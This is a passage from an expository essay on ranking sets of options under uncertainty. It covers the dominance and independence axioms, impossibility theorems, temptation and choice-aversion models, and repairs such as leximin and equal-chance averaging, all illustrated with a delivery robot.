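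A spare option is worth much less if it is likely to fail along with the option it would replace. If the storm that removes outcome 3 also removes outcome 1, then {1, 3} is worth 5, the same as {3}.

Barberà and Grodal consider rankings without ties, with the empty menu included at the bottom. They show that if such a ranking is strictly monotone, some set of option values and survival probabilities can produce it. This is almost the same as Kreps's result, because an option that has disappeared affects the ranking of menus in the same way as one that has become worthless. We can treat the twelve goals above as twelve equally likely accidents. For example, the four goals that need either a or b become four accidents in which only a and b survive. If every surviving option is worth 1, the menus rank exactly as before.

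The two interpretations differ once we ask which probabilities are plausible. It is often natural to assume that each option survives or disappears independently of the others. Let *m* be the most valuable option, with survival probability *q*. Adding it to a menu A then gives

V(A ∪ {m}) = q × (value of m) + (1 − q) × V(A).

The agent takes *m* if it survives and is otherwise left with its old menu. So adding the most valuable option to two menus can never reverse their order. But in the ranking that the twelve accidents produce, adding *any* of the three options reverses the order of the other two. Barberà and colleagues conclude that independent survival cannot explain this ranking. When they wrote their survey in 2001, nobody had worked out exactly which rankings independent survival can explain.

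### Two axioms called independence

Whether the agent is uncertain about its goals or about which options will be available, it assigns every menu a number, so its ranking is complete and transitive however many options there are. It maximises expected utility in the ordinary way, but decides in two steps. It violates independence, but not expected utility theory's axiom of that name, which is about a different operation.

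In the robot's case, {a} is worth 1.5 and {b} is worth 1. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot gets the menu it chose or gets {x}, which is also worth 1.5. Choosing {a} is then worth ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.5, and choosing {b} is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.25. {a} is still better, as the expected-utility axiom requires. Adding x to the menu instead lets the robot wait until it knows its goal and use x only if it needs it, which is worth more to a robot with b than to one with a.

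The theorems about chance allow the agent to keep independence, since ranking menus by doubling weights satisfies even the strict version. That ranking is a special case of Kreps's formula. Suppose exactly one of the outcomes 1, 2 and 3 will have any value, with probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. If the outcomes have weights 1, 2 and 4, the expected value of a menu is its total weight divided by seven. Strict independence holds because no outcome can substitute for another. An agent with two roads to the same address has good reason to violate the axiom, because either road can substitute for the other.

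Such an agent may also violate the *upper* half of dominance, if we call one option better than another when the agent would rather have it alone. Suppose the parcels-or-groceries robot could have a parcel van worth 3 for parcels and 0 for groceries, a refrigerated van worth 0 for parcels and 3 for groceries, and an all-purpose van worth 2 for either. Alone, the all-purpose van is the best of the three, with an expected value of 2 against 1.5 for each of the others. But a robot that has both specialised vans already expects 3 and will never use the all-purpose one. Adding an option that is better than everything on the menu can therefore leave the menu's value unchanged. This cannot happen when the menu has only one option, because the larger menu is at least as good as the new option alone, which is better than the old one.

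## Imperfect control: when an extra bad option does harm

A bad option is harmless only if the agent can decline it every time. A delivery robot that misreads a label or turns into the wrong corridor may end up taking a bad option on its menu by mistake.

### A robot that sometimes slips

Suppose the robot takes the best outcome on its menu with probability 1 − *e*. With probability *e* it slips and gets a random member of the menu, each with the same chance. If we name outcomes by their values, so that outcome 9 is worth 9, a menu A is worth

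V(A) = (1 − e) × max(A) + e × average(A).

With *e* = 0 this is the best-element ranking, and with *e* = 1 it ranks menus by their averages. For every *e* above zero, it satisfies both halves of dominance. The proof needs only the definitions:

- Upper half: if x is better than everything in A, adding it raises both the maximum and the average, so V rises.
- Lower half: if x is worse than everything in A, adding it leaves the maximum unchanged. If A has *n* outcomes, the average falls by (average(A) − x)/(n + 1), so V falls by *e* times that amount.

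Even an error rate of one in a million therefore makes the robot's ranking satisfy the half of dominance that a perfectly reliable robot can reject. V gives every menu a number, so the ranking is complete and transitive. By the Kannai-Peleg theorem, it must then violate independence when there are six or more outcomes.

Four outcomes are enough for this robot, for the same reason as when we rank sets by their averages. Menus with the same best outcome have the same maximum, so the ties in Kannai and Peleg's lemma would again require equal averages.

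Here is a violation with an error rate of 0.1:

| Menu | 0.9 × maximum | 0.1 × average | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 9} | 8.1 | 0.45 | 8.55 |
| {8} | 7.2 | 0.8 | 8 |
| {0, 9, 10} | 9 | 0.63 | 9.63 |
| {8, 10} | 9 | 0.9 | 9.9 |

The robot prefers {0, 9} to {8}, but if we add outcome 10 to both menus, it prefers {8, 10} to {0, 9, 10}. Without 10, it accepts a small risk of outcome 0 because it can usually get 9 instead of 8. Once it can usually get 10 from either menu, that risk is no longer worth taking.

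The same reversal occurs at every error rate above zero and below 2/9. The second preference weakens as slips become rarer. {8, 10} is better by only 8*e*/3, which is less than 0.003 if the robot slips once in a thousand choices. Independence concerns only the direction of a preference, so even a difference this small violates it.

If x is not a new best outcome, adding it to a menu A of *n* outcomes changes the menu's value by e × (x − average(A))/(n + 1). So an extra option harms the robot exactly when it is worse than the menu's average. Adding outcome 4 to {0, 10} lowers the menu's value from 9.5 to about 9.47, while adding outcome 9 raises it to about 9.63, because a slip is then less likely to end in outcome 0.

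Uniform slips again make a menu's value depend on what we count as one option. If the robot can fail in three equally bad ways, and we list each as a separate outcome, the value of {0, 9} falls from 8.55 to about 8.33. A real robot's error rate does not depend on how we write the list. But the proof of dominance does not need uniform slips. It requires only that every outcome on the menu has some chance of resulting from a slip, and that adding an outcome leaves the relative odds of the old ones unchanged. If slips can never lead to the new bad outcome, adding it makes no difference.

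### Choice aversion

Large mistakes are usually rarer than small ones. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, use a model with this feature. Each option has a positive weight that grows exponentially with its value, and the agent picks an option with a probability equal to its share of the menu's total weight. When no further choices follow, a menu of *n* options is worth

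log(total weight) − κ × log(n).

κ (kappa) measures *choice aversion*, or how heavily the agent penalises large menus. This formula ranks menus in the same order as their total weight divided by n to the power κ. With κ = 0 the agent ranks menus by total weight, as the doubling-weights robot does, and with κ = 1 it ranks them by average weight. These are the two methods in Fishburn's remark, and values of κ between 0 and 1 give methods between them.

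Fudenberg and Strzalecki prove that adding an option improves a menu of *n* options exactly when the agent would pick it from the enlarged menu with a probability above 1 − (n/(n + 1))^κ. For a menu that starts with one option, this threshold is 0 if κ = 0, one half if κ = 1 and three quarters if κ = 2. An agent with κ = 2 can therefore reject a second option that is slightly better than the first. From the same condition we can work out which axioms each kind of agent satisfies, if options of every value are available:

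| Choice aversion | Upper half of dominance | Lower half of dominance | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| κ between 0 and 1 | Yes | No | No |
| κ = 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| κ above 1 | No | Yes | No |

Only κ = 1 gives both halves of dominance. Fudenberg and Strzalecki suggest that an agent with κ = 1 may want to drop worse-than-average options for fear of choosing them by accident. In *Essays on Decision Theory*, Ke (2015) also models a decision-maker who anticipates her own mistakes and may be averse to making choices.

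Independence fails for every κ above zero. Suppose the agent slightly prefers a menu of two options to a menu of one, and we add the same excellent option to both. The new option supplies most of the weight in each menu, so the penalty for size decides the comparison and the agent now prefers the smaller menu. For example, with κ = 1, a menu with weights 1 and 8 scores 4.5, and a menu with weight 4 scores 4. After we add an option of weight 10 to both, the larger menu scores about 6.3 and the smaller one scores 7.

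The same formula can also describe an agent that finds it tiring to consider many options. Fudenberg and Strzalecki say they would sometimes prefer one great option to a menu that adds several awful ones, because choosing takes effort and people make mistakes. In their model, an agent with κ = 0 also likes to choose early, while one with κ of at least 1 prefers to delay the choice. They knew of no evidence on how often people combine these tastes.

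### Options with uncertain consequences

Control can also fail after the agent has chosen. In Walter Bossert's *Opportunity sets and uncertain consequences* (2000), each option on a menu has a set of possible consequences. One ranking orders menus by the total number of possible consequences minus the number of options, and another by the average number of consequences. Barberà and colleagues relate rankings of this kind to Amartya Sen's idea that a menu can be valuable because it gives information about consequences.

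Neither ranking considers how good the consequences are, so dominance does not apply to them directly. But the difference between totals and averages matters here too. If we count consequences separately for each option, an option with five possible consequences always adds four to the first score, so adding it to two menus cannot reverse their order. Adding an option can reverse an order based on averages. Suppose fewer consequences per option is better. A menu whose only option has two possible consequences then beats a menu whose options have one and four, since the averages are 2 and 2.5. If we add an option with ten possible consequences to both, the averages become 6 and 5, and the second menu wins.

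An extra option can harm an agent that maximises expected value only if the agent might end up with it against its own judgement, or if merely having the option makes the agent worse off. Risky consequences alone are not enough. If the robot can reliably avoid a road that often floods, having that road on its menu does no harm.

### Temptation

An extra option can harm an agent if it is hard to resist. The main example in *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) is a person who wants a vegetarian lunch but knows in the morning that she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. She may prefer a restaurant that serves only vegetarian food, even if she would resist the hamburger at a restaurant that served both. Gul and Pesendorfer say that an agent has a *preference for commitment* if it strictly prefers some subset of a menu to the whole menu. Such a preference violates monotonicity.

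Their formula gives each option two values. *u* measures how good the option is by the agent's own considered judgement, and *v* measures how tempting it is. A menu is worth

U(A) = max{u(x) + v(x) : x in A} − max{v(y) : y in A}.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has *u* = 5 and *v* = 0, and the hamburger has *u* = 2 and *v* = 2. Alone, the dish is worth 5 and the hamburger is worth 2. The menu with both is worth 5 − 2 = 3, because the person chooses the dish but the effort of resisting the hamburger reduces the menu's value by 2. If the hamburger's *v* were 4, she would give in, and the menu would be worth only 2.

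The central axiom is *set betweenness*: if A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B. The combined menu must be no better than the better of the two menus and no worse than the worse one. The idea is that an option the person does not choose can only hurt her, and only the most tempting option does so.

Set betweenness implies weak versions of both halves of dominance. By combining single-option menus one at a time, we can show that no menu is better than its best option alone or worse than its worst option alone. Adding an option worse than everything on a menu therefore cannot improve it, and adding one better than everything on it cannot make it worse. But the menu's value may stay the same. If we add a soup with *u* = 4 and *v* = 0 to the vegetarian dish, the menu is still worth 5, because passing up the soup takes no self-control.

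Because of these ties, the theorems do not show that every such agent violates independence. An agent that feels no temptation ranks menus by their best option and satisfies it. The person choosing lunch does not. Add a cake with *u* = 1 and *v* = 2 to these two menus:

- {soup} is worth 4, and {dish, hamburger} is worth 3.
- {soup, cake} is worth 4 − 2 = 2, but {dish, hamburger, cake} is still worth 3.

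The cake makes the first menu worse by introducing temptation, but it doesn't harm the second because the hamburger is already just as tempting. Gul and Pesendorfer do assume an axiom called independence, but it is the one from expected utility theory, applied to mixtures of menus.

The robot that slips can violate set betweenness. With an error rate of 0.1, it prefers {0, 10} to {9}, by 9.5 to 9, but it prefers {0, 9, 10} to both. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that random temptation can have this effect, as can temptation that builds up as menus grow, but they exclude both to stay close to the standard theory. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, object that set betweenness rules out plausible kinds of temptation. The working-paper version instead describes temptation by the condition that, for any menu, the agent would rather commit to some single option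 than keep its flexibility. The robot that slips meets this condition, because its best outcome alone is always worth more than a menu that also contains worse ones.

### Options that someone else may use

An extra option can also harm the agent if someone else might choose it. Suppose a dispatcher takes control of the robot one day in ten and always chooses the outcome that the robot likes least. A menu is worth 0.9 times its best outcome plus 0.1 times its worst. Both halves of dominance hold, because a new best outcome raises the first part and a new worst outcome lowers the second. The earlier example again violates independence. The menu {0, 9} beats {8} by 8.1 to 8, but when 10 is added to both, {8, 10} beats {0, 9, 10} by 9.8 to 9.

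Gul and Pesendorfer's formula produces the same ranking if *v* is −0.1 times *u*, which makes the worst options the most tempting. Lipman and Pesendorfer's survey of these models, *Temptation* (2011), describes such agents as having the strongest possible preference for commitment. Whenever their menu has more than one option, they would be better off without at least one of those options.

Most other parties are neither enemies nor perfect allies. If the dispatcher shares the robot's goals, an extra bad option does no harm. If their goals differ, an extra option can help even though the robot would never choose it. Suppose the dispatcher would choose 0 from the menu {0, 9}, but would choose 7 if it were available. Adding 7 raises the menu's value from 8.1 to 8.8.

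Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, study a general model of this situation. The agent does not know which preference will govern the later choice, so it values a menu by averaging its own *u* over what each possible chooser would pick. Although the paper is mainly about temptation, they point out that the chooser may also be nature or another agent with control rights. Chatterjee and Krishna (2009), in *A "Dual Self" Representation for Stochastic Temptation*, use a simpler version in which an "alter ego" sometimes makes the choice.

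Dekel and Lipman prove that Gul and Pesendorfer's agent ranks menus exactly as if it faced such a random chooser. The chooser maximises *v* + *a* × *u*, where *a* is a random number between 0 and 1. In the lunch example, it picks the vegetarian dish when 5*a* is greater than 2 + 2*a*, which happens one third of the time. The menu is therefore worth ⅓ × 5 + ⅔ × 2 = 3, as before. A person's choices between menus are the same whether she always resists with effort or gives in two thirds of the time, so we have to see what she eats to tell which she does.

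The other party can also be the agent's own future self, a case the economist Robert Strotz studied in 1955. In Kreps's model, the agent's later goal determines both what it chooses and what that choice is worth. In Strotz's, the later self chooses by its own tastes, but the present self judges the result.

This difference can turn a valuable option into a harmful one. The robot in the earlier example is equally likely to want to deliver parcels or groceries tomorrow, and it can add a grocery option worth 2 to a parcel option worth 3. If it judges tomorrow by whichever goal it will then have, the grocery option adds 1 to expected value, as before. If it cares tonight only about parcels, the same option lowers expected value by ½ × 3 = 1.5, because its future self may deliver groceries when it would otherwise have had to deliver parcels. So the prospect of new goals gives an agent a reason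 to keep options open only if it cares now about satisfying those goals.

### Removing one's own options

Some people do choose to restrict themselves. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe a 2009 experiment by Casari in which people chose between $100 and a later payment of $110. Of these people, 65% took the $100 when it was close but preferred to wait for the $110 when both payments were further off. Casari offered this group a chance to commit in advance to the larger payment, which would remove the earlier one from their future menu. When commitment was free, 61.5% accepted, but only 17.9% did when it cost $2.

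In a field experiment by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 28.8% of the bank customers who were offered a locked savings account took it, although it paid the same interest as an ordinary one. Thaler and Benartzi found that 78% of employees joined a plan to put part of future pay rises into retirement savings, and 80% of those stayed through at least four rises. The savings account is better evidence that some people want to remove options, since employees could evidently leave the retirement plan.

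Commitment can also save an agent from choosing repeatedly. Fudenberg and Strzalecki consider a reader who can subscribe to a magazine or decide each week whether to buy it. If the price is ignored, a reader who would skip one issue in four leans towards subscribing only if κ is above about 0.42. For a reader who would skip one issue in ten, the threshold is about 0.15, because subscribing takes away less flexibility.

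An agent that sometimes slips and is unsure of its goals has to weigh the flexibility an extra option gives it against the risk of choosing that option by mistake. Suppose the delivery robot will adopt whichever goal it gets tomorrow, and slips with probability 0.1. If *q* is the probability that groceries will matter, adding the grocery option to the parcel option changes the menu's expected value by 2.05*q* − 0.15, which is positive only when *q* is above about 7%. When *q* is 50%, the addition is worth 0.875, compared with 1 for a robot that never slips. When *q* is 1%, the addition lowers the expected value by about 0.13, so the robot should be willing to give up as much as that to remove the option.

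The principle that more options are better therefore fails when the harm an option may do exceeds its value as insurance. The robot can still compare any two menus, so it violates the independence axiom, not completeness.

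## Ways out that keep every set in the comparison

When chance, a mistake or another party may determine the outcome, dominance is hard to reject, because a new worst outcome might happen. An agent that still has to consider every set must instead leave some sets unranked, apply dominance less widely, or weaken independence. A good test of each repair is how it compares {3} with {2, 4}. For the delivery robot, this means choosing between delivering two parcels for certain and a gamble that delivers either one or three.

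### Leaving some sets unranked

Barberà and colleagues trace the simplest incomplete ranking to a remark in Kannai and Peleg's paper. This *best-and-worst partial ranking* counts set A as at least as good as set B only if A's best outcome is at least as good as B's best and A's worst is at least as good as B's worst. It puts {2, 5} above {1, 4}, but it does not rank {3} against {2, 4}, because 4 is better than 3 and 2 is worse.

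Dominance holds because adding a new best outcome improves a set's best and leaves its worst unchanged, while adding a new worst outcome lowers its worst and leaves its best unchanged. To check independence, suppose A ≻ B and add x to both sets. The best outcome of A ∪ {x} is the better of x and A's old best, so it is still at least as good as the best outcome of B ∪ {x}. The same goes for the worst outcomes. A ∪ {x} therefore ranks at least as high as B ∪ {x}, though the strict preference may become a tie.

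Strict independence fails because of such ties. The ranking puts {3} above {2, 3}, but adding outcome 1 to both gives them the same best and worst outcomes, so they tie. No other incomplete ranking can avoid this problem, because the Barberà-Pattanaik proof does not assume completeness.

Bossert (1989), in *On the extension of preferences over a set to the power set*, showed that this is the only transitive ranking that satisfies dominance, independence and neutrality when there are five or more outcomes. Barberà and colleagues extended the result to four. The earlier four-outcome proof with neutrality showed that neither {3} nor {2, 4} can be better than the other, and that a tie leads to a contradiction. If the ranking may be incomplete, the two sets must therefore be unranked.

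An agent that accepts these axioms must therefore leave unranked exactly those pairs in which one set lies strictly between the best and worst outcomes of the other. With three outcomes, the agent can rank 19 of the 21 pairs of sets, while Kelly's rule ranks 14. With six outcomes, the agent leaves 396 of the 1,953 pairs unranked, about a fifth.

### Acting when two sets are unranked

A robot at a fork has to take one of the routes even if it does not rank them. It can rule out any route that is worse than another available one and pick any of the rest, but this can leave it worse off if it has to choose more than once. Suppose the robot has {3} and someone offers it {1, 4} instead. The two sets are unranked, so it may swap. If it is then offered {2} for {1, 4}, it may swap again and end up with {2}, which is worse than the {3} it started with. It can avoid this by refusing any set that is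 worse than one it has already given up, but then it has to remember what it gave up.

The robot's choices can also reverse in the way independence seems meant to prevent. If it picks {3} over {2, 4}, adding outcome 1 to both sets makes it choose {1, 2, 4} over {1, 3}, because the worst outcomes are now the same and 4 is better than 3. If it picks {2, 4} instead, adding outcome 5 to both sets makes it choose {3, 5} over {2, 4, 5}. Neither reversal violates independence, because the robot had no preference between the original sets. But leaving the sets unranked is little help to anyone who thinks adding the same outcome to both sets should never change which one an agent chooses.

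A cautious robot might settle every unranked pair of sets by taking the one with the better worst outcome. It would then act as if it compared worst outcomes first and used best outcomes to break ties. A bold robot would act as if it compared best outcomes first and used worst outcomes to break ties. Pattanaik, Xu and Bossert (2000) proposed both of these complete rankings but mistakenly included independence among the axioms that characterize them, as the reversals above show.

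Arlegi's *A note on Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu's “Choice under complete uncertainty”* (2003) pointed out the mistake and gave a corrected characterization that keeps as much of the original as possible. The 2001 version of Barberà and colleagues' survey repeats the mistaken characterization, so readers may still come across it.

### Applying dominance only to single outcomes

If we require only simple dominance, which covers adding one outcome to a one-outcome set, complete and transitive rankings can also satisfy independence for any number of outcomes. For example, we can rank sets by their worst outcomes. Among sets with the same worst outcome, we put the one-outcome set at the bottom and let the others tie.

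Simple dominance holds because {2} has a better worst outcome than {1, 2}, and {1, 2} beats {1} by the tie-break. Independence also holds. Once we add the same outcome to both sets, each has at least two members, so only their worst outcomes matter, and the addition cannot reverse the order of those outcomes.

This ranking puts {3} above {2, 4}. Its mirror image, which ranks sets by their best outcomes and puts the one-outcome set at the top, ranks {2, 4} above {3}. Geist and Endriss also give four-outcome examples of both kinds of ranking. Simple dominance and independence therefore allow an agent to be either cautious or bold about this pair.

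The cost is that the ranking ties {1, 2} with {1, 6}. A robot that might deliver nothing would not care whether the other possibility was one parcel or all five. Less crude rankings exist, but with six outcomes every complete and transitive one must tie {1, 4} with {1, 5} or tie {2, 6} with {3, 6}. Kannai and Peleg's argument shows why:

- If {4} ≻ {2, 5}, adding outcome 1 and using the lemma gives {1, 4} ≽ {1, 5}. Independence also gives {1, 5} ≽ {1, 4}, because {5} ≻ {4}, so the two sets tie.
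- Otherwise {2, 5} ≽ {4} ≻ {3}, and adding outcome 6 gives {2, 6} ≽ {3, 6}. Independence again gives the reverse, so these two sets tie.

Full dominance ruled out both ties. Simple dominance allows them, but an agent that accepts one is indifferent to a clear improvement in what might happen to it. In their search, Geist and Endriss found a corresponding impossibility theorem, which shows that with six outcomes, no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy simple dominance and independence while also treating every improvement to the better or the worse member of a pair as an improvement to the pair. Denicolo' (1994), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Extending Orders*, proved another impossibility theorem using the condition that if x is better than y, then {x, z} must be better than {y, z}, which covers both kinds of improvement.

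### Keeping part of independence

A ranking of sets can satisfy both full dominance and completeness if independence applies in fewer cases. Bossert and Slinko (2004), in *Relative uncertainty aversion and additively representable set rankings*, apply it only when the two sets have the same worst outcome and the outcome added to both is better than everything in them, or when they have the same best outcome and the added outcome is worse than everything in them. This *conditional independence* is still enough to prove Kannai and Peleg's lemma, so each set ties with the pair of its best and worst outcomes.

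Bossert and Slinko show that the complete rankings satisfying dominance and conditional independence are exactly those that depend only on a set's best and worst outcomes and rank the set higher whenever either improves. The cautious and bold rankings both qualify. So does scoring a set by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, as the robot with the hostile dispatcher did. If each outcome's value is its number, {3} beats {2, 4} when the worst outcome has more than half the weight and loses when it has less.

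The family therefore allows different attitudes to uncertainty, and Bossert and Slinko propose a way to compare them. An agent that prefers both {2} and {3} to {1, 4} is more averse to uncertainty than one that prefers only {3} to {1, 4}. To make such comparisons consistent across all sets, they need another axiom about moving the best or worst outcomes of two sets by one step.

*Leximin* uses more of the set. It compares the worst outcomes first. If they are the same, it removes them and compares the next worst, and so on. If one set runs out first, leximin prefers the larger set. This is the reverse of the leximax ordering for chance, which starts from the best outcomes and prefers the set that runs out first. Both satisfy full dominance, but leximin prefers {3} to {2, 4}, while leximax prefers {2, 4} to {3}.

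Barberà and colleagues report that Pattanaik and Bezalel Peleg characterized leximin and leximax by combining dominance and neutrality with restricted forms of strict independence. For leximin, adding the same new outcome to both sets must preserve a preference between them if that outcome is worse than everything in both. Leximin meets this condition because it removes the shared worst outcome and returns to the old comparison. Adding any new outcome to both sets must also preserve the preference if the original sets have no outcome in common. Leximax satisfies the same conditions, except that the new outcome in the first one must be better than everything in both sets.

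Neither rule satisfies independence in general. Leximin ranks {1, 2} above {1}, but adding outcome 3 to both sets reverses the order. It then ranks {1, 3} above {1, 2, 3}, because it ignores the shared outcome 1 and 3 beats 2. Kannai and Peleg's proof only ever adds an outcome that is better than everything in both sets or worse than everything in both. With six outcomes, therefore, no complete and transitive ranking that satisfies dominance can protect preferences against both kinds of addition. Leximin protects them when the added outcome is the worst, and leximax does so when it is the best.

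*Median rules*, which Shmuel Nitzan and Pattanaik characterized, compare sets by their middle outcomes instead of their best and worst. A set with an odd number of outcomes ties with its middle one, and a set with an even number ties with its middle two. For example, two axioms together imply {1, 2, 3} ~ {2}. A form of neutrality requires {1, 2, 3} to compare with {2} as {4, 5, 6} compares with {5}. A duality axiom requires any preference to reverse when the order of the outcomes is reversed. Matching 1, 2, 3 with 6, 5, 4 reverses the order, so any preference between {1, 2, 3} and {2} would have to be reversed between {4, 5, 6} and {5}. Only a tie satisfies both axioms.

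Median rules do not settle {3} against {2, 4}, because the middle pair of {2, 4} is the whole set. If we value each middle pair at its midpoint, {3} and {2, 4} tie, and full dominance holds because a new best outcome always raises the median and a new worst one always lowers it. But independence fails. {2, 6} ranks above {3, 4}, with medians of 4 and 3.5, but adding outcome 1 to both reverses the ranking, since {1, 2, 6} has median 2 and {1, 3, 4} has median 3.

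### Equal chances

The most familiar repair is to use probabilities and drop independence. If the agent treats all outcomes in a set as equally likely, it ranks sets by their average value. If we again name outcomes by their values, {5} is worth 5 and {0, 9} is worth 4.5, so the agent prefers {5}. If we add a disaster worth −10 to both sets, {−10, 5} is worth −2.5 and {−10, 0, 9} is worth about −0.33. The preference reverses because the disaster is more likely in the smaller set.

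Equal chances are only one possible assumption. Gravel, Marchant and Sen (2016), in *Conditional Expected Utility Criteria for Decision Making under Ignorance or Objective Ambiguity*, study a more general rule that gives each outcome x a value u(x) and a positive plausibility weight w(x):

V(A) = Σ w(x)u(x) / Σ w(x), adding up over the outcomes in A.

Dominance still holds because V is an average. If the disaster has weight *w* and the other outcomes have weight 1, the preference for {5} reverses only if *w* is greater than 1/14. If the disaster is less plausible than that, the agent still prefers the set that contained only 5.

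Gravel and colleagues use an example about money to object to rules based on best and worst outcomes. One decision can earn either $1 or $1,000,000, and another can earn any whole number of dollars from $0 to $999,999. Such rules favour the first decision because its best and worst outcomes are each a dollar higher. If each decision's outcomes are equally likely, the first also has the higher average, but only by a dollar, so even a slightly risk-averse person would prefer the second. Gravel and colleagues also object that under rules such as maximin and leximin, everyone who prefers more money to less must rank all such decisions identically. Under a rule that treats outcomes as equally likely, people can rank the decisions differently because they can value the same amounts differently.

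The next table compares the complete rankings and the partial one. Outcomes are worth their numbers.

| Rule | Gives up | {3} or {2, 4} | {2} or {1, 6} | {1, 6} or {1, 5, 6} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-and-worst partial ranking | Completeness | Unranked | Unranked | Tie |
| Worst outcome, then one-outcome sets last | Full dominance | {3} | {2} | Tie |
| Worst outcome, then best | Independence | {3} | {2} | Tie |
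| Best outcome, then worst | Independence | {2, 4} | {1, 6} | Tie |
| Average of best and worst | Independence | Tie | {1, 6} | Tie |
| Leximin | Independence | {3} | {2} | {1, 6} |
| Leximax | Independence | {2, 4} | {1, 6} | {1, 5, 6} |
| Median, with pairs at their midpoint | Independence | Tie | {1, 6} | {1, 5, 6} |
| Equal chances | Independence | Tie | {1, 6} | {1, 5, 6} |

The last column shows whether adding a near-success to a gamble between total failure and total success improves the gamble under each rule. Under most of the rules, the addition makes no difference. Under leximin it makes the gamble worse, because after removing outcome 1 the rule compares 6 with 5. Under the median rule it makes the gamble better, but that rule has a worse flaw, since it ties {1, 4, 5} with {4} and so ignores the chance of delivering nothing.

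Assigning equal chances takes every outcome into account, but the result depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If outcome 9 in the earlier example could happen in two equally good ways, and we list them separately, the value of {0, 9} rises from 4.5 to 6 and the set beats {5}. Plausibility weights can fix this by splitting the weight of 9 between its two versions. The agent then needs some idea of how plausible each outcome is, which a completely ignorant agent does not have.

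### Was independence ever a demand of rationality?

For an agent that uses probabilities, independence for sets is much stronger than the "very mild monotonicity requirement" Kannai and Peleg describe in their abstract. The independence axiom of expected utility theory preserves the preference for {5} only if the disaster is equally likely on both routes, and the sets alone don't determine whether it is. An agent can therefore satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory and still violate independence for sets, so independence for sets cannot be a general requirement of rationality.

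Experiments suggest that most people do not treat it as one. Vrijdags ran two experiments for *Min and Max induced rankings*, with 101 and 131 participants, most of them students. A container of a hundred tickets represented each set. The tickets were marked with the amounts in the set, in unknown proportions, and one drawn at random would determine the prize in euros. Participants made every choice twice so that Vrijdags could separate real preferences from mistakes, and ten of them played for real money.

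An estimated 97% satisfied dominance. Everyone who chose between {100} and {95, 90} was estimated to prefer {100}, but when both sets also contained 10, about 94% preferred {95, 90, 10} to {100, 10}. In three choices designed to tell the rules apart, 82% followed the pattern expected under equal chances, and about 6% followed the patterns of rules that start from the worst or the best outcome. All 101 participants in one experiment chose {20, 2} over {20, 1} both times, which is evidence against repairs that rank such pairs as equal.

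Assuming that people treat the outcomes as equally likely doesn't explain all their choices. Nearly half preferred {35, 4, 3} to {35, 3}, although the first set has a lower average. Vrijdags suggests that some people like having the uncertainty spread over more outcomes. These results show what people do when they don't know the odds, but people may be wrong to treat unknown proportions as equal.

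The best defence of independence is that an agent in complete ignorance cannot justify such odds. Barberà and colleagues, like Bossert and Slinko, point out that the number of possible situations leading to an outcome may only reflect an arbitrary way of dividing them up. There may also be too many situations to consider. Without odds, the agent cannot argue that the disaster is less likely in the larger set, so it loses the usual reason for reversing its preference. Kannai and Peleg's lemma then looks less like a defect, because a ranking that uses only the best and worst outcomes does not change when we split an outcome into several equally good versions.

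An agent can have a reason to reverse a preference that does not depend on odds, which weakens this defence. Under leximin, the possibility of outcome 2 is good news when the alternative is 1 and bad news when it is 3. Dominance already allows the same addition to improve one set and worsen another. Independence limits such differences, and ignorance of the odds does not explain why it should. In *On Some Axioms for Ranking Sets of Alternatives*, Barbera, Barrett and Pattanaik (1984) describe two such axioms as fairly mild but their consequence, that only the best and worst outcomes matter, as restrictive. That consequence may be a reason to doubt the axioms.

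If the robot has any evidence about which outcomes are likelier, it should use that evidence and drop independence, since the other repairs ignore it. If it has none, it can use the best-and-worst partial ranking to eliminate any route whose best and worst outcomes are both worse than another route's, or where one is worse and the other equal. To choose among the remaining routes, it needs an attitude to uncertainty, which the axioms do not supply. For example, it could always take the route whose worst outcome is least bad, and accept that adding the same outcome to two routes will sometimes change its choice.

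## Ways out that compare fewer sets

Both impossibility theorems require the agent to rank every non-empty set of outcomes. Six outcomes make 63 such sets, and a delivery robot may never meet most of them. *Domain restriction* keeps dominance, independence and completeness, but the ranking has to cover only some of the sets. In *From order lifting to social ranking*, Ravier, Konieczny and colleagues give the example of a moviegoer who can rank streaming services, each offering a set of films, but has expressed no preference about other combinations of films. They think preferences over all possible sets are rare in practice.

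The axioms apply less often on a smaller domain. Dominance compares A with A ∪ {x} only if both sets are in the domain, and independence applies only if A, B, A ∪ {x} and B ∪ {x} are all in the domain. If every set in the domain has the same number of outcomes, neither axiom ever applies, so any ranking satisfies both.

### Removing a single set

A much smaller restriction can be enough. With three outcomes, dominance and strict independence become compatible if we remove {3}. Maly gives this ranking of the other six sets:

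{2, 3} ≻ {2} ≻ {1, 2, 3} ≻ {1, 3} ≻ {1, 2} ≻ {1}

The Barberà-Pattanaik proof needed {3} ≻ {2, 3}, and {3} is no longer there to compare.

With six outcomes, dominance is compatible with plain independence if the agent doesn't have to compare {1, 2} with other sets. The Kannai-Peleg proof that the agent cannot prefer {4} to {2, 5} relies on {1, 2, 5} being at least as good as {1, 5}. This follows from {1, 2} ≻ {1} by adding outcome 5 to both sets. Without {1, 2}, the agent can prefer {4} to {2, 5}.

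Which sets we remove matters, though. As Maly points out, the Kannai-Peleg proof never uses a set that contains both the best and the worst outcome, so we could remove all 16 of those sets and the contradiction would remain.

The ranking that Maly and colleagues construct for the 62 remaining sets is consistent but hard to defend. It puts every set that contains both 1 and 2 at the bottom, below {1}. The robot would therefore choose a route that is certain to deliver nothing over one with possible outcomes {1, 2, 6}, which might deliver all five parcels. Dominance would normally rule this out in two steps, by adding outcome 2 to {1} and then outcome 6 to {1, 2}, but {1, 2} is not among the 62 sets.

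We could require *set-dominance*, a version of the axiom that allows us to add several better outcomes, or several worse ones, at once. This gives {1, 2, 6} ≻ {1} directly. But it also brings back the contradiction, as a variation on Kannai and Peleg's argument shows:

- {1, 2, 3} ≻ {1} by set-dominance, so {1, 2, 3, 5} ≽ {1, 5}, adding outcome 5.
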